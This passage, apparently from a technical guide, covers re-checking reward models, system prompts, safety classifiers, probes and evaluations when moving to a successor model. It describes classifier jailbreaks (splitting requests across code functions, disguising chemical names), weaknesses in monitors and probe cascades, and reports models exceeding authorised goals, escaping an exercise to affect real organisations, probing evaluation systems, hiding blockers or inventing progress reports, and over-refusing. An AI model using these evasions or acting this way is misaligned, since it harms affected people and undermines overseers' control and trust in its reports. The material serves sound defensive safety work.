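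### Checks before reusing a reward model

The most informative check is to have people choose between pairs of the successor's answers and count how often the reward model agrees, then repeat this with the same people on the old model's answers. With 400 pairs from each model, a drop in agreement from 72% to 66% would only just be distinguishable from sampling noise. The successor's two answers may also be closer in quality, which makes the choice harder for both people and the reward model. Having two people label each pair helps because it shows whether they also disagree with each other more often than they did on the old model's answers.

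A team can also check a reward model without labels. Dou and colleagues took 1,000 prompts, sampled two answers to each, and computed the difference between their reward scores. These differences varied less as training changed the policy, which the researchers interpret as the reward model losing its ability to tell answers apart. A team can run the same prompts through the old model and the successor and compare the spread of the differences. A narrower spread for the successor is only a warning, because its answers may really be more alike. An unchanged spread doesn't show that the reward model ranks answers correctly.

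The team can also compare the reward model with graders that are unlikely to share its mistakes, such as a reward model built from another model family or a language model that marks against the rubric. The successor shouldn't be the only grader of its own answers. People should read the answers on which the graders disagree most, especially those with very high rewards, since a policy would learn to imitate them. Agreement between graders is weaker evidence, because they might all prefer long answers. Liu and colleagues note that combining reward models reduces the exploitation of their errors but doesn't eliminate it.

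All of these checks use answers from before the policy has trained on the reward model, so they can miss errors that appear only under optimisation. To look for those errors, the team can do a short trial run in which it trains a copy of the successor against the reward model, saves it at regular intervals, and has people compare each saved version's answers with those from the start. If the reward keeps rising after people have stopped preferring the newer answers, the team should stop training at that point and collect new comparisons of that version's answers.

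## System prompts

Changing a reward model takes new comparisons and a training run, but a team can edit a system prompt in minutes. Developers therefore use system prompts for many safety rules that apply to one product. A typical prompt:

- sets the scope, for example that the assistant only answers questions about a bank's accounts;
- lists requests to refuse, and what to offer instead;
- gives permissions for tools, such as which files an agent may delete without asking;
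- sets reporting duties, such as telling the user about a test that failed.

A successor accepts the old prompt without any error, but it may apply a rule too weakly, or apply it to cases that the team never had in mind. A simple way to measure what an instruction does on a particular model is

effect = rate of bad behaviour without the instruction − rate with it.

Suppose the old model deleted files without asking in 10% of test tasks, and an instruction cut this to 1%. If the successor deletes files without asking in 1% of tasks with or without the instruction, the instruction no longer reduces these deletions, and it may do harm by making the model ask permission for trivial edits.

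The evidence on system prompts comes from large commercial models, unlike most of the evidence on the other artifacts. It is mainly advice and test results from Anthropic and OpenAI about new versions of their own models. Developers rarely publish the lineage of such models, so it is hard to tell how much of each change comes from new post-training and how much from a new pretraining run.

### What the migration guides tell developers to change

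Anthropic sells its Claude models under names such as Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, each followed by a version number. Its *Prompting best practices* links to nine guides for different current models. Anthropic advises developers to retest a technique recommended for one model before using it on another. The table lists some of the changes Anthropic recommends.

| Instruction in the old prompt | What the newer model does | Advice |
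|---|---|---|
| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when…" | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may use the tool too often | write "Use this tool when…" |
| "If in doubt, use [tool]" | Opus 4.6 uses it too often | describe when the tool helps |
| none, because older models did extra work unasked | Claude 4 models follow instructions more literally | ask for the extra work |
| "verify your answer before you finish" | Opus 5 checks its work anyway, and now checks too much | delete the instruction |
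| keep progress updates brief | Fable 5.1 already writes few updates | delete it and ask for updates |
| explain your reasoning in the answer | Fable 5 may refuse | read the model's separate reasoning output |

The first two changes have the same cause. Developers used capital letters and blanket rules because older models often failed to use their tools, but newer models respond more strongly to the system prompt. A successor could overuse a safety tool for the same reason. If the prompt has an emphatic rule to alert a human moderator whenever a user mentions self-harm, a more responsive model might also send an alert about a nurse who asks for training material on self-harm.

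The third row covers the opposite problem, an instruction missing from the old prompt. In a 2025 guide to Claude 4, Anthropic warned that developers might have to explicitly request the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier models. A safety team should look for similar gaps. For instance, an old model may have warned users about drug interactions without being told to.

The last two rows could weaken oversight directly. Opus 5 writes longer answers than earlier models, so a team might tell it to be brief. If the team moves the same prompt to Fable 5.1, people supervising a long task may see hardly any reports of what the agent is doing. A team may also have asked for the model's reasoning so that someone could check it, but on Fable 5 that request can cause refusals.

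Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes an optional setting that sends requests declined by Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 then has to follow a system prompt that a team may have tuned only for Fable 5. According to Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, about 5% of Fable sessions end up on Opus 4.8, so teams that use this setting should test their prompts on both models.

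A system prompt may not need rewriting for a new model version. Anthropic's *為 Claude Fable 5.1 撰寫提示*, a Chinese edition of the guide to Fable 5.1, says that prompts for Fable 5 should work well on 5.1 unchanged. It also recommends repeating any tests of the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, because the same setting produces different amounts of thinking on the two models. A prompt test should therefore use the effort setting that users will get.

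A few techniques fail with an error. Developers could once write the first words of Claude's answer, known as a prefill, and some did this to get around unnecessary refusals. Since Claude 4.6, a request that ends with a prefill returns an error, so developers at least find out immediately.

### How much of an old prompt the successor needs

The largest published cut to a system prompt was made to that of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt contained rules such as "default to writing no comments", which suited older models because their comments were often wrong. The new prompt instructs the model to write code that matches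 the surrounding code.

Many of the old rules had also started to conflict. In Anthropic's use of Claude Code, a single request could contain one instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. The model usually inferred what the user wanted, but doing so took effort. Teams should therefore test a safety instruction inside the complete prompt, because another line may weaken it.

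However, coding evaluations are a poor test of whether safety rules can be removed. Shihipar explains that the strictest rules were originally meant to prevent worst cases such as deleted files, and that Anthropic could remove many of them. But if a rule prevents one disastrous deletion in 10,000 tasks, an evaluation of 1,000 tasks without the rule has only about a 10% chance of including one. A team that shortens its prompt also needs tests designed to provoke the behavior that the removed rules prohibited.

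Newer models don't reliably need fewer safety rules. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.6 might delete files or post to outside services if the prompt doesn't tell it to ask first. Anthropic also recommends explicit limits for Fable 5, which occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email.

Some new OpenAI models have been more likely than their predecessors to exceed their instructions, and others less likely. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. A team that had dropped its rules about scope after GPT-5.5 would therefore have needed them again for GPT-5.6. OpenAI later built a test from an incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, to see whether models would exceed their instructions when a task was difficult or impossible. When it announced GPT-6 Astra,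 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had exceeded its authorised goal in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The test left out the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

Some companies now keep a different prompt for each model. Product Compass captured Claude Code's prompts and found that the Opus prompt had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830, or to 514 with the memory feature turned off. Anthropic also publishes the system prompts of its consumer apps, and Willison (2026) noticed in September that each model now had its own page. The Haiku 4.5 page has two versions of the prompt, from October 2025 and January 2026, so a prompt can also change while the model stays the same.

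### The instructions that OpenAI added to Codex

In November 2026, OpenAI used a prompt to address a fault in two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol. Both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

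This is good evidence that a prompt can restore reporting that has worsened in a successor model. But the prompt protects only people who use the model through Codex. A company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 has to write and test its own prompt.

The repair is also specific to GPT-6.2's fault. Suppose a model omits obstacles from its reports on 20% of blocked tasks, and an instruction prevents four fifths of those omissions. The instruction improves 16 reports in every 100. If the next model omits obstacles in only 2% of blocked tasks, the same instruction can improve at most 2 reports in 100. It could still do harm, for example if the new model starts listing every trivial delay and users stop reading its reports. The next model might also have a different fault that the instruction wouldn't address, such as mentioning a missing file but inventing its contents.

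Anthropic found a similar repair for Fable 5, which was to tell the model to check each claim in a progress report against an actual result from one of its tools. In Anthropic's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated invented progress reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Anthropic's experience with Opus 5 is a reason to test the instruction before copying it into later prompts, because Opus 5 checks its own work too much when a prompt asks for more checking.

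Training changes can also alter what a system prompt has to do. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models had become easier to jailbreak. If a company wrote its own refusal instructions to compensate for a more permissive model, those instructions combined with the adjusted boundaries could now turn away legitimate users.

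### Testing and revising one instruction

Anthropic publishes an instruction for apps that may receive questions about medicine, and its wording varies between models. When someone asks how much of a non-prescription medicine to give a child, Claude must go by the product's label, not its memory. Developers should copy the version for their model exactly. Every version includes this requirement, but two also forbid doses calculated from the child's weight, and one of those two tells the model to answer adults as usual. Anthropic doesn't explain the differences. The additions look like fixes, the first for a model that got around the rule and the second for a model that also applied it to adults.

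A team could find such problems with a prompt regression test, which is a stored set of conversations, each with a rule for judging the answer. The team reruns the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt. Suppose its old prompt reads "CRITICAL: NEVER give a dose from memory", and the old model used the rest of the prompt to interpret this as a rule about children. The team writes 200 questions about a child's dose, with no label available, and 200 from adults about their own medicine. The results below are invented.

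| Model and wording | Gave a child's dose without the label | Withheld an adult's dose |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old wording | 6 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Successor, no instruction | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
| Successor, old wording | 0 of 200 | 71 of 200 |
| Successor, first revision | 14 of 200 | 3 of 200 |
| Successor, second revision | 2 of 200 | 4 of 200 |

The second row shows that the successor still needs an instruction. With the old wording, it never gives a child's dose, which would have looked like an improvement if the team had tested only the questions about children. But it also turns away more than a third of the adults.

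The first revision drops the capital letters and states the scope: "When a medicine is for a child, take the dose only from the product's label. Answer adults asking about their own medicine as usual." This fixes the over-application. The team reads the 14 failures and finds that the successor calculated those doses from the child's weight instead of recalling them. The new wording doesn't clearly forbid this, so the second revision also forbids calculated doses.

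The successor failed only twice in 200 questions, compared with six failures for the old model, but these numbers are too small to show that the successor is now better. The successor's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1% and 3.6%. The team also adjusted the prompt's wording to these questions, so it should confirm the result on new ones. It helps to ask each question more than once, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

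Reporting duties need tests in which something goes wrong. The team can give an agent a task that depends on a missing file and check whether the final report mentions that the file is missing. The team should also include tasks without obstacles, to see whether the agent starts to report problems that don't exist.

OpenAI seems to carry tests of this kind from one release to the next. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on a broken search tool and on respecting warnings. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) covers both topics again and has a section called "Blocker Deception". The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) includes that topic too. Tests can become outdated, as a later section explains, but these lasted through at least one change of model.

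### What to store with each instruction

If a team stores only the final prompt, whoever inherits it can't tell which lines are requirements and which compensate for an earlier model's behavior. It's safer to store the two kinds of lines separately.

| Part | In the medicine example | For the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | a child's dose comes only from the label | keep |
| Reason | a small error can seriously harm an infant | keep |
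| Tests | questions about children and adults, with marking rules | keep, and add new failures |
| Clarifications | calculated doses also count; answer adults as usual | test with and without |
| Emphasis | "CRITICAL", "NEVER" | try removing it first |
| History | which model had the fault, and when | keep, to explain the wording |

It also helps to include the reason for an instruction in the prompt. Anthropic gives the example of telling Claude not to use ellipses because a speech program will read the answer aloud, and reports that the model can generalise from such an explanation. A reason may also keep working after a change of model better than emphasis does, since it doesn't depend on how strongly the old model reacted to capital letters, but the team would have to test it like any other wording.

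Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview* cautions that a better prompt isn't always the best answer to a failed test. On Fable 5.2, for example, an instruction to answer directly didn't stop the model from thinking first at medium effort or above, so developers have to lower the effort setting instead. Developers can likewise enforce permissions in software. If an agent must never delete a customer database, the team can withhold the password that would let it do so, and that restriction will work the same way on every successor.

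## Classifiers that read inputs and outputs

A text classifier scores the user's request, the assistant's answer or both, and the team blocks whatever scores above a threshold. The classifier doesn't use the assistant's activations, so a team can attach it to any successor, even one pretrained from scratch with a new architecture. If the classifier takes only requests as input, its scores on a stored set of requests will be the same after the switch.

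However, the successor may write different text, and it may be able to help with harm that the old model couldn't. The evidence on this comes from large commercial models, mostly Anthropic's. Anthropic has used similar classifiers on successive Claude models, but it usually changed the classifiers or the tests at the same time, and it doesn't publish the models' lineage. The results therefore can't isolate the effect of a new assistant.

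### How a text classifier goes stale

Five kinds of change can cause trouble:

- New styles of output. The classifier learned from older models' answers, and the successor may phrase or format the same content differently.
- Longer reasoning and answers. Some classifiers score an answer while the assistant is writing it and can stop it at any point, so a longer answer has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If every 1,000 tokens of harmless text carry a 0.01% chance of one, an answer of 2,000 tokens has a 0.02% chance and an agent's output of 50,000 tokens has a 0.5% chance.
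- Tool calls. An agent can put harmful material into a file or into code that it sends to another program. A classifier that receives only the chat messages will miss it.
- New abilities. A successor may understand disguised requests that confused the old model, or give expert help where the old model gave only background.
- Changed harm categories. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and building cutting-edge AI. A classifier trained only on weapons would have no reason to flag the last two.

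*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions. The model normally answered 74% correctly, but only 32% and 49% with two jailbreaks that scatter the request across a longer text and disguise the answer. An attacker who gets past the classifier this way therefore gets worse answers, which provides some protection. A more capable successor might lose less accuracy to the same disguise, which would reduce that protection even if the classifier stayed the same.

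### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's method:

1. People write a constitution, which here means a list of harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, "purifying restricted chemicals" is harmful and "explaining high-school chemistry" is harmless. (This is a different document from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude itself.)
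2. A language model with no training to refuse writes requests in every category, and answers to them.
3. Other steps vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. The team fine-tunes a language model on the results, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless text.
5. The team sets a threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably low.

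Only the first step needs much human writing, so the method makes it fairly easy to rebuild a classifier when the categories change. Sharma and colleagues rebuilt their own this way. Their first prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people attacked it for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of their reports contained detailed answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

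The researchers then wrote a new constitution covering chemical weapons, with a much longer list of harmless topics, and trained smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The assistant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, blocked 14% of a test set of new jailbreaks by itself and over 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the assistant.

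### The later versions

The 2025 design had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found two ways around it. An attacker could scatter a request across several functions of code and ask the assistant to reassemble it. An attacker could also tell the assistant to call chemicals by innocent names, such as those of food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request.

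They therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. Later they put a filter that uses less compute in front of it, first a small language model and then a linear probe. The table shows the number of serious jailbreaks. A jailbreak is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

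| System | Assistant it guarded | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals of real traffic | Compute (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

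The compute saving is the clearest result. If the first system added about 24% to the compute needed to run the assistant, as it did in Sharma and colleagues' test, the last one would add less than 1%.

The ranking by security is less certain. One more jailbreak against the last system would have doubled its rate and made it look worse than the two before it. Together, the three newer systems had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the first. This is moderate evidence that security improved, although Anthropic also changed half the questions and gave attackers more information partway through. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

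The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first seems. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

### When Anthropic retrained its classifiers

Anthropic doesn't closely tie classifier retraining to model releases. The exchange classifier that guarded Opus 4 was apparently the request classifier from the system that had guarded Sonnet 3.7, with no special training for this use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues doubt that the change of assistant affected their comparison much, because earlier work had found that the system's security depends most on the classifier. That is reasonable, but they didn't test it by using the same classifier with both assistants.

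The researchers next trained two new classifiers to guard the same assistant, Opus 4, mainly to save compute. They trained the main classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the first-stage filter from an internal model about a third of its size.

Anthropic did the same with a product, Fable 5, in August 2026. Fable 5 had launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses, updated the training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests going to the less capable model by about 85%. The main fault was in the old definition of what to block, and a team that kept the classifier because it seemed to work could easily have carried that fault over to the next model.

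Fable 5.1 followed a few weeks later. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had deployed with Fable 5 because it judged that the new model still fell short of the next threshold for biological risk. Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, so Anthropic gave the cyber safeguards a wider safety margin, which means blocking more requests that are probably harmless. It also decided to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, and improved the classifiers enough that they raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch.

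Anthropic sensibly began by measuring what the successor could do in each domain, then changed the safeguards where its abilities had changed. Testing only whether the old classifier still recognised the old examples would not have revealed the reason for the wider margin.

### Reusing the assistant's own computation

A separate classifier has to process every request from scratch, even though the assistant already processes the same text. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to avoid this duplication. One was a linear probe on the assistant's activations. The other was a copy of the assistant's last layer, retrained to label requests as harmful or not. The copy takes its input from the layer below, so it reuses nearly all of the assistant's computation. The assistant keeps its original last layer, so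 its answers don't change.

They trained both kinds on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them about biological weapons, and compared them with separate classifiers of several sizes. The harmful test prompts included 2,500 that had got past Claude's defences in earlier red teaming. The compute each classifier uses is given as a percentage of the compute needed to run the assistant. Figures marked with an asterisk are illustrative because the true ones are confidential.

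| Monitor | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% | rises with size |
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1%* | below the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1%* | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | about the same as the 25% classifier |

Retraining up to 16 layers instead of one brought no clear gain. The accuracy measure covers false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, so it reflects practical use better than an ordinary AUC would. But the test prompts came from attackers who had targeted other classifiers, and someone who targeted these monitors directly might succeed more often.

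Saving compute this way ties the monitor to one model, because the retrained layer, like the probe, depends on the assistant's internal coordinates. After a new pretraining run, a lab could keep using the old monitor by running the old model alongside the new one, but that would take far more compute than a separate classifier.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends mostly on how much traffic the service handles between releases. Suppose a service spends $10 million on running its assistant before the next model replaces it. A separate classifier at 25% of that costs $2.5 million, and a retrained layer at 4.25% costs $425,000. The service could spend about $2 million on rebuilding and retesting the layer and still save money. A service that spends $100,000 would save only about $21,000, which might not pay for one round of testing. Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming programme paid out $95,000.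 A small company, or one that changes models every few weeks, will often spend less with the separate classifier.

### A cascade is only as portable as its first stage

Anthropic's cheapest system combines the two approaches. A probe on the assistant's activations scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

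Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the two make fairly different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either alone. But when they are combined, most of the protection now depends on the assistant's internals.

Suppose the probe sends any exchange that scores above 0 to the classifier, and the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 1.5. (These thresholds are invented.) A harmful exchange gets 2 from the probe and 3 from the classifier, for a final score of 2.45, so the system blocks it. If an update lowers all the probe's scores by 3, as can happen to a frozen probe, the same exchange gets −1, and the classifier, which would still have given it a 3, never runs. Even if the exchange reached the classifier, its final score would be only 0.8, too low for the system to block it.

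A team can't assume that a cascade will survive a model change just because it contains a text classifier. The safest approach during the switch is probably to send all traffic to the classifier, with a threshold set for its score alone, until a new probe has passed its tests. This would multiply the classifier's running cost by about 18 for that period.

Training the new probe takes little data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained theirs on about a quarter of the exchanges they had for the classifiers, and more examples didn't help. They built the experimental probe on Sonnet 4 and the production one on Sonnet 4.5. A lab that refits the probe for a successor should add some of the successor's answers to the training data.

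### Google's probes and changes in deployment

Google's tests of its probes for cyber misuse show how much a monitor's performance can drop when the inputs change but the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on about 3,000 mostly short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens, on long conversations, and on traffic from a different Google product. They compared the probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts.

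| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.05% |
| Improved probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 0.2% |

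The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. If 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 9,950 tokens score −1, the average is about −0.9, and the prompt looks harmless. The improved probe takes weighted averages over short windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, so surrounding text can't dilute the signal. If a successor accepts much longer inputs, the linear probe could fail in this way even if its weights still fit the new model.

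Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. A lab would bear that expense again for every successor, so a design that learns from short prompts saves more money the more often the lab changes models. The designs seem reusable. Kramár and colleagues trained new probes of the same types on Gemma 2 9B for unrelated tasks, and the best ones beat ordinary logistic regression by about 3 points of AUC.

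The three Gemini models were given the same classifier prompt, yet Pro missed nearly twice as many short attacks as Flash and raised fewer false alarms. These models are different sizes from the same generation, but there is no reason to expect a newer model to behave more predictably. A lab that upgrades the model behind a prompted classifier should measure both error rates again, even if the new model is better at everything else.

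The improved probe cost over 10,000 times less to run than the Gemini classifiers. When Flash handled the 8% of prompts where the probe was unsure, the overall error rate was lower than with either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### Guards that take their policy as text

A trained classifier has its harm categories built into its weights, so changing the categories requires generating new data and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) presents an alternative in two open models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The models take a written policy along with the text to be judged and reason about whether the text violates the policy. If a successor model creates a new risk, such as distillation, the team can add a paragraph to the policy and start testing the same day.

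OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the guards on several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if every label was right. The larger guard scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The much bigger GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, the general model that OpenAI fine-tuned to make the larger guard, scored 32.5%. The guards' accuracy on each policy is higher than these scores suggest. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a guard that is right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. But a 14% error rate on a single policy would still be far too high for automatic blocking.

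OpenAI cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform the guards, and that the guards take a lot of time and compute. Its own similar system uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content to examine. A small classifier trained only to look for biology won't send a request about distillation to the guard, however well the new policy describes it.

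A policy guard is therefore most useful in the first weeks after a switch, when the team has a new category and few examples. Once people have checked the guard's labels, the team can use them to train a faster classifier.

### Testing on the successor's text

A team can start by running stored harmless requests through the successor and counting how many of the new answers the classifier flags. It counts long answers and tasks that use tools separately.

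Measuring detection is harder because the successor refuses most harmful requests, so it produces few harmful answers to test on. A developer can generate harmful answers with a version of the successor that has had no refusal training, as Sharma and colleagues did for their training data. A company that only rents the model has to rely on jailbreaks or answers from other models. Either one can then compare the classifier's detection rates on the old and new models' answers to the same questions. A sample of 300 answers from each model is barely enough to reveal a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 90%.

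Testers should also attack the whole system, because a new assistant often comes with new serving software. In Sharma and colleagues' programme, one apparent breakthrough came from a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, so testing its scores would not have revealed the bug.

Monitors that read the assistant's written reasoning take text as input, so they will run on any successor that provides its reasoning. But recent system cards, including Anthropic's for Fable 5.1, report signs that this reasoning can become less informative in a newer model. If a monitor raises fewer alarms after a switch, the team should test it on tasks where the successor is known to have misbehaved before they conclude that the successor is safer.

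## Evaluations, and when old results may stand in for new ones

Most of the checks described so far compare the old model's results on a test with the successor's. This works only if the test measures the same thing in both models. Some tests need weeks of experts' time, so labs can't repeat every test for every release and have to decide which old results still apply. The evidence here comes mainly from successive releases of large commercial models.

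### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a lab tests whether an agent stays inside its sandbox, the closed environment where it is supposed to work, by giving it 400 tasks that tempt it to leave. Software, often called a harness or scaffold, gives the agent its tools and keeps it running. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, decides whether each run broke the rules. The grader finds 12 violations in the 400 runs, and the lab infers that the agent can work overnight without supervision.

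| Part | How it ages | What to do for a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | become too easy, leak into training data, stop resembling real use | keep, and add unpublished ones |
| Software | holds back a stronger model, or fails to contain it | update, then rerun the old model as well |
| Grader | misses new ways of cheating, or changes when the lab upgrades it | have it re-mark some old answers |
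| Result | remains true of the old model in the old set-up | keep, with a full record of the set-up |
| Inference | assumes the old model's abilities and habits | make the argument again |

When a lab replaces its model, the inference drawn from an old evaluation is usually the first part to stop holding. The old agent may have stayed in its sandbox because it couldn't find the way out. If so, the same 12 violations would be little reassurance about a successor that can find it.

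Old test software can also be dangerous to run. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that affected real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI has since changed the practice. In another AISI test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, and AISI reports that the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation systems. A weaker model would probably have failed the task without anyone noticing the mistake.

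Graders also need updating to catch this sort of behaviour. AISI revised its monitor for cheating several times and tested it on cheating that people had found by hand, but still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. If a successor cheats in ways the monitor misses, the measured rate could fall while the true rate rises.

### Saturation

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard maths problems from the research group Epoch AI, saturated in little over a year. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems (13%), and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

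The first and last scores come from different sets of problems because Epoch revised the benchmark in June 2026. According to systems-analysis.ru, the new Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. A score of 97.6% would mean solving 40 of the 41 private problems. If the revision had only removed five unsolved problems, GPT-5.4 Pro's score would have gone from 18 out of 48 to 18 out of 43, or 42%. So the revision probably explains little of the rise, unless it also corrected many answers.

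A team can still use Tier 4 to find out whether a new model is much worse at maths than Astra, but even a far better model could solve only one more problem than Astra did.

For safety, saturation is most harmful in rule-out tests. These are tasks a model must be able to do before it could do some dangerous job, so failing them is evidence that it can't do the job. Passing them is much weaker evidence that it can, because the real job is longer and messier. Anthropic has five such tasks for automated AI research, with thresholds measured in hours of human work. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that recent frontier models have passed the highest threshold on all but one of them, and that the suite is no longer critical to its decisions about those models.

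Anthropic's argument for its strongest model at the time, Mythos 5, therefore rested on other evidence. The company had not seen AI double its pace of progress for a sustained period, and the model didn't seem close to replacing its researchers. Both are harder to measure than a test score and harder for outsiders to check.

The old suite was still useful for testing a weaker model. Sonnet 5 missed the highest listed threshold on three of the five tasks, so its scores gave a rough measure of its ability. When a lab retires a test because its largest model has saturated it, it makes sense to keep the test for smaller models in the series.

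Tests of bad behaviour saturate near zero. If an agent breaks the rules in 0 of 400 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. A successor that also scores 0 could have a true rate several times higher or lower. To detect the difference, the team needs stronger temptations or many more runs.

### Contamination and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that developers used for years to compare coding models. A model gets a description of a bug and the unfixed code, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

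The first reason was that many of the tests were wrong. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In one case the tests required a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

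Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If they are impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge can't score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement didn't exist.

The second reason was that models already knew some of the problems or their fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning for one of them included information from the release notes that described the required change. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original human fixes or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

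Contamination tends to favour the successor, because its training data usually extends to a later date. A public test can therefore show progress between two equally good models. In tests of dangerous abilities, this produces a false alarm or makes a real one hard to interpret. According to an analysis of OpenAI's announcement, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The rebuilt version may also be harder for other reasons, so memory may not explain the whole gap. In tests of refusal, contamination makes a successor look safer than it is if the model has learned to refuse the published prompts.

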